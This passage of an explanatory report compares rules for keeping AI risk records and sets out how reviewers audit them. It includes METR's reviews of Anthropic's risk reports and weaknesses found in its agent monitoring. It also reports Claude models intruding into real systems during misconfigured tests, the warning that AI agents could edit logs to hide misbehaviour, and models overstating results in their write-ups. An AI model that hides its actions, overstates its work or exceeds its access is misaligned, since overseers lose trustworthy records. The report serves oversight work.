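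Despite the exclusion, banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls for generative AI through their ordinary risk management. The OCC also announced that it would request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Still, the supervisors could have eased the requirements for small banks and kept the one-sentence test about unfamiliar parties for large ones.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

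The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires documentation for systems it classes as high-risk. One group of these is systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing between job applicants. The other is AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and lifts. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

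Article 9 requires the provider to have a risk management system that is "established, implemented, documented and maintained", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The first steps, set out in activeMind.legal's *Article 9*, are to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and then to estimate and evaluate them. A summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, adds that any remaining risk must be acceptable.

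Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider has to write technical documentation before the system reaches the market and then keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, and many of them match the fields of a good risk record:

- the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
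- where the data came from and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom people will use the system
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk
- an explanation of why the performance measures suit the system

The delivery company's "Night performance tested, risk acceptable" would fail several of these requirements. But Annex IV has gaps. It does not explicitly require the probability and severity of each harm, the uncertainty around a test result, failed analyses, or the name of whoever accepted the residual risk. It does require "a detailed description of the risk management system", which a strict authority could read as including what the system found, since Article 9 requires providers to estimate their risks and document the process.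 A less conscientious provider could describe its procedure at length and leave out results such as the 24% miss rate on blurred images.

Technical standards may settle what has to be recorded. The German engineering association VDE names EN 18228 as a standard that supports Article 9 of the EU AI Act. The Spanish AI agency AESIA's guide to technical documentation has a separate section on undesired results and sources of risk.

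None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, so companies would have had to comply with rules that had not been fully explained.

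Some systems will never need the Annex IV file. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type as long as it makes no significant change to the design. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could supply private employers for years without writing any of this documentation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. How much the exemption matters will depend on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change. If they don't, a firm could retrain its model from scratch and still be exempt.

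The European Union has reduced the burden in other ways. Small and medium-sized firms, and now those slightly larger, may use a simplified form. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that those laws can apply in place of parts of the AI Act. Machinery now falls almost entirely under its own law, which will receive matching requirements by August 2028. This is reasonable, since two overlapping files on one machine are likely to contradict each other eventually. But a reviewer will have to find out which law applied before judging whether a record is complete.

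Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market, however long people use it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*. If hospital software launched in 2029 misses a tumour and the patient dies in 2041, the supplier may have lawfully destroyed the file in 2039. The article leaves each member state to decide how its authorities will still get the documents if a provider goes bankrupt.

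National authorities and notified bodies, the approved organisations that check some products before sale, may see the file. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can get it through the national authority. The Commission's AI Office directly supervises certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and ask staff to explain them. They may also order a company to keep any data and documents they consider necessary, which could include the underlying test images that Annex IV doesn't mention. By contrast, the provisions on technical documentation don't give a rejected job applicant the right to read the file.

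### General-purpose models in the European Union

The European Union has a Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part about systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter on systemic risks.

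The Code comes closer than the other rules here to requiring a full risk record. Under Measure 3.3, a company must model each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art, starting from written scenarios. Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The company puts the results in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office.

Measure 7.3 covers most of what a reviewer would want from this report. The company must describe:

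- the results of its risk modelling, and its estimates
- its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model
- the risk with protective measures in place, compared with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities
- all evaluation results that bear on the risk, with the tasks, the scoring and the way testers prompted the model
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

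Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and to explain how it decided to go ahead. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The hospital set a condition of this kind when it decided that its acceptance lapses if a quarter of images are blurred. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company must update the report. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months even if none occurs, with a log of what changed and why.

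Some of the requirements are loose. A risk estimate under Measure 3.4 can be a number, but the Code's examples also include the single word "moderate". Two companies could therefore report "moderate" for risks that differ by a factor of a hundred, and the AI Office would have to work out the difference from the rest of their reports.

Five samples are also very few. If a scoring program wrongly marks 10% of a model's dangerous answers as harmless, the chance that five random samples contain none of these errors is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even if all five are scored correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. The samples show a reader what the test was like, and the AI Office can ask for more if it wants to check the scores.

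A more serious gap is that the Code sets no retention period for records of the key decisions in a company's risk assessment or its reasons for choosing certain methods. Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They must also "keep track of" the decisions and reasons, but they need not collect this material in one place until the AI Office asks for it. A company could comply honestly by searching through old messages when the request arrives. It could also be tempted to write the explanation only then, when it already knows how things turned out. The Code warns of a similar danger in its passage on serious incidents, where it says that scattered information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns that something has gone wrong. Documentation of such incidents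 must be kept for at least five years.

Companies must normally give the AI Office the Model Report by the day the model reaches the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but its interim version must already contain the reasons for proceeding. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safety measures. An outside researcher may therefore learn that a company judged a risk acceptable without seeing its estimate of that risk.

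### Medical devices and published prediction models

The supplier of the hospital's tumour-detection software must also deal with older rules. Makers of medical devices generally follow ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management whose current edition dates from 2019. It requires a risk management file in which a reader can trace each hazard through the risk analysis, the evaluation of the risk, the protective measures and the residual risk. The maker must also record who carried out the analysis, when, and for which device, and set criteria for acceptable risk in a plan. The file may refer to documents stored elsewhere, so it can stay short.

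This suits the hospital's purposes better than anything in a model card, because it links test results to hazards and hazards to decisions. The main difficulty is that the standard covers every kind of device, from bandages to pacemakers, and has no instruction to check for leakage between training and test data or for groups missing from the dataset. ISO/TS 24971-2, a supplement on machine learning, is guidance on applying ISO 14971, so a maker can't rely on it to find out what is legally required.

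The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has been more specific about machine learning. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that makers submit a risk assessment, a description of the training and test data, and performance results for relevant subgroups with their uncertainty. Separate guidance from December 2024 lets a maker get approval in advance for planned changes to a model. The maker must describe each change, the tests it must pass and its possible effects on patients. Few other arrangements require a company to commit to its acceptance criteria before it sees the results.

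In the European Union, makers must keep a medical device's technical documentation for ten years after the last unit reaches the market, or fifteen for implants. The AI Act appears to count from the launch instead, which is less safe because a product can stay on sale for a decade. American makers must keep their quality records for the device's expected lifetime, and for at least two years after its release.

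FDA inspectors can read these records, and since February 2026 they can also read companies' internal audit reports, which an older rule had shielded. This will make it easier for inspectors to see which problems a company knew about. But staff may write less frankly when they expect a regulator to read the report, which is why the exemption existed. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

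In academic publishing, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for papers on models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. Researchers should report where the data came from, how they handled missing values, and how well the model performed, with confidence intervals and results for key subgroups. They should also state whether the protocol, data and code are available. Anyone with access to the journal can read this information, and the paper stays in the literature indefinitely.

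The checklist would have exposed the problem with the kidney model trained on data that were 93.6% male. But it is a guide to reporting research, so it has no items for hazards, acceptance limits or the person who accepted the risk. A paper could satisfy all 27 items without establishing whether any hospital should use the model it describes.

### Road vehicles and aircraft

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on certain roads while the driver remains available to take over. It has been in force since 2021, and countries that apply it can approve such cars for sale. Its approach to records would suit the delivery company's vans well, although the regulation would not cover them on city streets.

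A manufacturer has to show the approval authority how it analysed the hazards. The regulation accepts failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees, systems-theoretic process analysis and similar methods. The authority also examines the manufacturer's test plans, pass criteria and results. These requirements cover both how risks were modelled and what the results were, but the regulation largely lets the manufacturer and the authority decide how much detail is enough.

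The manufacturer gives the authority a formal documentation package to keep. It retains the confidential analysis but opens it for inspection, for instance at its engineering offices. Both must remain available for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. This protects trade secrets while letting the authority see more than a summary. However, the most revealing material stays with the manufacturer, which has the most to lose from it, and a later investigator must rely on the manufacturer to have preserved it unchanged.

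Most of the EU's AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. But when the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management and technical documentation. Aircraft makers will therefore have to wait for the aviation rules to learn exactly what they must record.

### State laws on frontier developers

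American states have begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These laws deal mostly with what developers must publish, and a company can publish a description of how it assesses risks without keeping the assessments themselves.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of risks from using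 models inside the company.

A company may remove trade secrets and dangerous details from what it publishes, but it must describe the reasons and keep the unredacted text for five years. This preserves the document, but not necessarily the analysis behind it. If a developer publishes a summary that rates the risk of AI-assisted ransomware as "low", with nothing redacted, the law imposes no general duty to keep the spreadsheet, expert estimates or discarded scenarios that led to that rating. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a careful company a reason to keep its evidence but might discourage a careless one from doing so.

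New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. This nearly matches the competent stranger test, and the five years would rightly have started when the model went out of use. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed amendments with the legislature that brought the act close to California's wording, which has no such requirement. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first version was better for anyone who wants to check a risk estimate later, though supporters of the amended act can reasonably argue that companies benefit from having similar rules in two large states.

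Illinois instead uses audits to reach the underlying analysis. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Auditors will ask for evidence, so a developer that has kept only its published framework will have difficulty in the first year. Whether the audits lead to good records will depend on what auditors have to check. If they check only that a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily.

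### The rules side by side

| Rules | Process | Results | Kept for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 2011 to April 2026 | Evidence for all modelling choices, assumptions and data | Validation results, comparisons with outcomes, overrides | No set period | Bank staff and supervisors |
| US banks since April 2026 (non-binding) | Key choices, assumptions and judgements | Little detail | No set period | Bank staff and supervisors |
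| EU high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Design choices, assumptions, data, test methods, risk management system | Signed test reports, accuracy by group, sources of risk | 10 years after the system reaches the market | National authorities, notified bodies and, for some systems, the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Risk modelling, assumptions, evaluation methods, how the company decided | Risk estimates, relevant evaluation results, samples, conditions for review | At least 10 years for evaluations and safety measures, no stated period for key decisions | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
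| Medical devices | Hazards, acceptance criteria, who did the analysis and when | Risk estimates, checks on protective measures, residual risk | EU: 10 years after the last unit, 15 for implants. US: device lifetime, at least 2 years | Regulators and, in the EU, notified bodies |
| TRIPOD+AI (research papers) | Data, missing values, methods | Performance with intervals and by subgroup | Indefinitely, in the published paper | Readers of the journal |
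| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Hazard analysis and test plans | Test results and criteria for passing | 10 years after production ends | Approval authority, with confidential analysis open to inspection |
| California SB 53 | Published framework | Published summaries of risk assessments | 5 years for redacted text, no general duty for the underlying analysis | The public, with some summaries for the state only |
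| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Published framework | Close to California's rules | No replication records, unlike the 2025 bill | The public and the state |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Depends largely on what auditors ask for | Independent auditors as well as the state |

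## How later reviewers use the record

Laws can give reviewers the right to see a risk record, but most let the reviewers decide how to check it. A thorough review has about six steps. The reviewer confirms that the record is authentic, traces its claims to the evidence, repeats some of the estimates, challenges the assumptions, looks for scenarios that nobody considered, and compares the predictions with what happened after launch. Few reviews include all six, mostly because reviewers lack access or time.

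### The steps of a review

Suppose the hospital has used its tumour-detection software for two years, and a reviewer receives the file behind the estimate of 3 deaths a year. After confirming that the hospital had the same file when it bought the software, the reviewer picks a few claims and traces each to its source. For the 24% miss rate on blurred images, for example, the reviewer should find a list of 100 images and the software's answer for each.

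A reviewer is more likely to find problems by tracing from the computer's job history to the record than the other way round. The reviewer picks ten test runs at random from the job history and looks for each one in the record. If three are missing, somebody left out results. A reviewer who starts from the record can't discover this, because every claim in it leads back to evidence that somebody chose to include.

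Numbering the claims makes an argument easier to trace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a self-assessment of catastrophic risks by the company that makes the Claude models. Its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims. A reviewer can accept claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and still reject claim 7, that the company has considered enough threats.

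The reviewer then repeats the most important estimates. Recalculating the figure of 3 deaths takes a minute, and rescoring the software's stored answers might take an afternoon. Rerunning a test can be harder. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged. Anthropic advises developers to document these settings so that others can reproduce the results.

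Re-performance can also show that a true statement is misleading. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right.

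A reviewer can challenge an assumption by changing it and seeing how the result changes. METR did this with its own work when it assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Brinsa, scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

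Reviewers sometimes object to the kind of evidence used. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier Anthropic report, criticises the company's use of a survey because METR's previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The review also identifies a missing scenario, in which AI speeds up research substantially before it can automate all of it.

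Reviewers need knowledge from outside the file to find a missing scenario. They can list the ways patients might be harmed before opening the hospital's list, because reading an existing list makes it harder to think of what it omits. *Pragmatic auditing* also proposes a shared database of past incidents that records the conditions in which each occurred and which protective measures failed or worked. Existing collections lack most of this detail.

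Finally, the reviewer compares the predictions with what happened. At 3 deaths a year, the hospital should expect about 6 in two years. If 9 patients have died, that is only weak evidence against the estimate, because even if the estimate is right, there is about a 15% chance of 9 or more deaths. The chance of 12 or more is only 2%. Earlier links in the event chain provide more cases to count. The hospital predicted that the software would miss 40 tumours a year and that radiologists would catch 30 of those. If they have caught only 20 a year, either the software is better than expected or the radiologists have come to rely on it. The reviewer needs the patients' later diagnoses to find out which.

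### What a reviewer needs besides documents

*Pragmatic auditing* distinguishes information that developers disclose from experiments that auditors run with access to the system. Auditors who have only disclosed documents must rely on their being correct, while auditors with access can check them. Most steps of a review need some of both:

| Step | Possible from the record alone | Also needed for a full check |
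|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Looking for dates and versions that conflict | A copy or fingerprint of the record that someone else holds |
| Tracing | Following references within the file | Data, code and job histories |
| Re-performance | Recalculating from recorded counts | The tested model, the test data and the exact settings |
| Assumptions | Recalculating with other values | New tests, and staff who can explain the choices |
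| Missing scenarios | Comparing the file with another list | Users, incident reports and the system itself |
| Predictions and outcomes | Finding out what the developer predicted | Monitoring data, complaints and later outcomes |

A protective measure can be weaker than its documentation suggests. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A review of the documents would probably have missed them, because the company could not have recorded weaknesses it did not know about.

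Reviewers also need to check where a measure operates. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on conversations through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A reviewer who tested the filters on the public product would have found them working, and would have needed traffic logs or a well-informed engineer to learn about the gap.

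Interviews are most useful for learning the reasons for modelling choices, which developers write down least often. They are a poor source of figures and dates, and under the financial auditors' standard they can't replace the written file.

### Whether the record is authentic

Reasons written down before a decision are better evidence than reasons given later, so a reviewer has to establish when each part of the record was written and whether anyone has changed it since.

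Version control software, which stores every change to a file with its author and date, gives some protection. But in Git, the most widely used program of this kind, the dates normally come from the user's own computer, and someone with the right permissions can rewrite the history.

A hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, makes it harder to change a record unnoticed. With a method such as SHA-256, changing one comma in a thousand-page record produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A company that keeps both the record and the fingerprint can still replace both, so it should give the fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, on the day it finishes the record. This also works for confidential files, because the outsider doesn't need to see the record.

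An append-only log extends the idea to a series of entries. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later ones. The recalculated fingerprints will no longer match any that outsiders already hold.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) presents a design for such a log for lending decisions. The lender first commits to a diagram of what may legitimately influence a decision, such as income, and what may not, such as sex. For each decision, the software produces a signed packet with the applicant's data, the prediction, the time, the model's identity and the diagram's fingerprint. It combines the packets' fingerprints in groups and keeps combining the results until one fingerprint is left. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets an auditor who holds the final fingerprint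 check one packet without downloading the others.

Their experiments also show the limits of this. They simulated a lender that discriminated directly by sex, and measured what share of decisions would change if the applicant's sex changed and all the legitimate influences stayed the same. The share was 43% with the correct diagram, but only 1.2% when the diagram left out the arrow from sex to the decision. That is well under their 5% limit, so the lender would have passed, and every packet could still have carried a valid signature.

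Hashes and append-only logs prove that nobody has altered an entry since an outsider received the hash, but not that the entry was true or that the company logged everything it should have. Kareem and Çeliktaş say that their system assumes an honest issuer. If a company ran twenty tests and logged only the best one, its record would still pass these checks.

An authentic log can also contain an unintentional error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A reviewer who confirmed that the instructions were recorded exactly could still have believed that the models were offline.

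The same investigation shows that a search of the logs can easily miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Having to share the files with an outsider seems to have prompted a more careful look.

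An AI agent that can edit files may be able to edit the log of its own actions. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record these systems' actions as critical to security. At a minimum, the agent should not be able to change or delete old entries.

### Records drafted by AI

AI now writes many of the documents that reviewers read, and it can make weak results sound strong. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could tell because it also had the results themselves. An auditor who receives only a summary cannot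 make that comparison.

Developers should keep the raw outputs beside any AI-written text, and record which model drafted the text, what files the model had and who checked the draft. Reviewers should trace the numbers in the text to the raw outputs before reading the argument.

AI drafting also makes it harder to judge when and why somebody made a choice. Reasons invented afterwards used to be easier to spot, because inventing them was tedious and people did it badly. A language model can write twelve plausible paragraphs on why the hospital chose a threshold, two years later and without being given the real reason. Good prose is therefore no longer evidence that anybody thought about the question at the time, which makes a dated fingerprint more useful as evidence than it used to be.

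Reviewers need AI themselves, though. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person working full-time would need more than 75 years to review them at one minute each. The company's *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This review may well catch contradictions that people missed, but it is a weak independent check because the assessment is about whether Claude models can be trusted.

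### What different reviewers ask of the record

The same file has to serve readers with different questions:

| Reviewer | Main question | What matters most in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Did staff follow the company's own rules? | Dates, approvals and unfinished actions |
| Supervisor | Does the company meet its legal duties? | The required contents, in a form that allows comparison between companies |
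| Outside evaluator | Is the conclusion about the risk correct? | Reasoning, assumptions and unfavourable results |
| Accident investigator | What happened, and what did people know beforehand? | Timed logs, earlier warnings and rejected alternatives |

Internal auditors usually have the best access but report to the organisation they are checking. One remedy is to publish an internal and an outside review together, as Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) did with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Two of their colleagues wrote the internal review, and METR wrote the outside one. METR reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic gave it drafts both with and without redactions. An evaluator with both versions can check whether the redacted public version is misleading.

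Accident investigators are the only reviewers who begin with a known harm. This helps them find the relevant part of the file, but it also makes them prone to hindsight bias. If a company estimated a risk at one in a thousand and the accident happened, the estimate may still have been reasonable. Developers therefore have an interest in keeping a record from before the launch, since it is their best protection against an unfair judgement.

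### Two pilot audits

*Pragmatic auditing* reports two early audits of real systems, and in both the auditors lacked material they needed. The auditors and the audited organisations belonged to the same consortium, etami, so hostility between them is unlikely to be the reason.

One system, from an industrial supplier, helped engineers calibrate a safety component that must work in any temperature and on a slope. The software ranked possible settings by performance, and an engineer chose one and applied it by hand. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead machine learning developer and the lead user interface designer. They left out data management because it belonged to older infrastructure that had already received substantial scrutiny.

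This safety product was close to market, but the auditors could not get the actual data and all the models from its development because some were no longer accessible. They could inspect documents and responsibilities but could not repeat the development tests. They also recommended documenting what performance was acceptable in different circumstances and which risks could be accepted, so the product apparently had no documented limit for judging its test results.

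The auditors' best finding was that the company presented the software as an aid to human experts but did not log which settings the engineers chose, so nobody could check whether they were exercising judgement or just taking the top recommendation. The auditors suggested logging the choices and running an experiment in which the software shows the settings in a shuffled order. If engineers still pick whatever is at the top, they are relying on the ranking. The hospital could test its radiologists in a similar way.

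The other system was the vision module of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises. The module analyses the patient's face and stops the exercise if it detects pain. Ethicists had already studied the project at length, but the work on data and models had not yet produced enough records for a full audit. The auditors therefore spent much of their effort specifying what the team should document, including the versions of its data and models. This was probably more useful than a verdict at such an early stage.

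*Pragmatic auditing* concludes that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before they plan the audit. The pilots also suggest starting early, because the robot's team could still create the missing records but the supplier could not recover files that no longer existed. Two pilots are too few to show how common such gaps are, and developers now have much better tools for storing models.

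### The Uber test-vehicle death

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

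Investigators used the car's excellent logs to establish that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake for another second, because Uber had built in a delay to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. Video from inside the car showed that the safety driver had spent much of the trip looking down, and phone records indicated that a television programme was streaming.

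The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. All of this left the remaining driver as the main protection. The logs could not show why anyone had judged this arrangement safe enough, and the company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager responsible for assessing risks.

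The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, poor oversight of drivers, and lack of adequate measures against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

A competent risk record would have included an estimate of how often a lone driver looks away for several seconds. Uber filmed its drivers and so could have made this estimate, but the NTSB found that the company rarely reviewed their behaviour. The record should also have covered the alternative Uber rejected, leaving the car's original braking system on. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with that system working. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

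The investigators could reconstruct the software's behaviour to a fraction of a second, but they found little about how Uber had accepted the risk, mainly that the company had lacked an adequate process. A written estimate of the risk might not have changed Uber's decision.

### METR's review of a risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one of them, misalignment, for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, after calling it very low in February.

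Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Within the six steps, they could examine the argument, its assumptions and its gaps, but could not trace claims to the raw files or run their own tests.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training than Anthropic did. The reason affects how long the conclusion holds. Good safeguards might also keep the risk acceptable for a somewhat more capable model, but a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities lapses as the models improve, which they do every few months. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

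For readers of the public report, METR's most useful finding was that Anthropic's monitoring of its models seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR based this on examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Whatever the motive for the redaction, it had made the monitoring look better. METR couldn't publish the examples, but it reported that they had lowered its confidence in the monitoring, which gave readers a reason to lower theirs. Any reviewer who sees restricted material could likewise report how it changed their judgement.

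Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR reports that it made only minor changes after the company's comments, and that none of them altered a conclusion. Readers have to take some of this on trust, because even an unused veto can influence reviewers who hope to be invited back.

For its next assessment, METR received more evidence but could publish less of it. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic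 in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for some redactions, but outsiders can't tell whether it justifies all of them. They can check only part of METR's method and have to decide how far to trust METR on the rest.

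### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement separate from the reviews above. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish their findings without approval, and Anthropic can require redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted content, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

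UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator at the top level when Anthropic announced the scheme.

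Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about the company's systems. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

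OpenAI promised to introduce a similar approach, according to UA.News. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

Unlike a reviewer who has only a finished report, embedded evaluators can compare the job history with the record, ask an engineer about an analysis in the week it was dropped, and see a risk estimate before anyone knows how the decision will turn out. But they may grow friendly with the people they assess. Six people can also look at only a small part of what a large AI company does, so the records still have to be good enough for them to know where to look.

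## Whether keeping such records makes systems safer

A good record in the hands of a capable reviewer does not make anyone safer by itself. The case for keeping risk records rests on four premises:

1. What developers don't record during development is soon lost.
2. Developers will keep records fully and truthfully.
3. Reviewers can find faults from the records.
4. What reviewers find changes decisions.

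All four premises have to hold for the same fault. If each held for 70% of faults, independently of the others, only 24% (0.7⁴) of faults would lead to a changed decision. The 70% is invented, but the example shows why strong evidence for one premise can't make up for weak evidence for another.

### What gets lost

The best evidence on lost information comes from attempts to repeat published machine learning results without the original team's help. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports attempts on 255 papers, all using new code written without looking at the original code. A paper counted as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up, and 162 papers (63.5%) met that standard. Raff kept no log of why the others failed, but recalls unclear notation, missing steps and missing settings as the main reasons.

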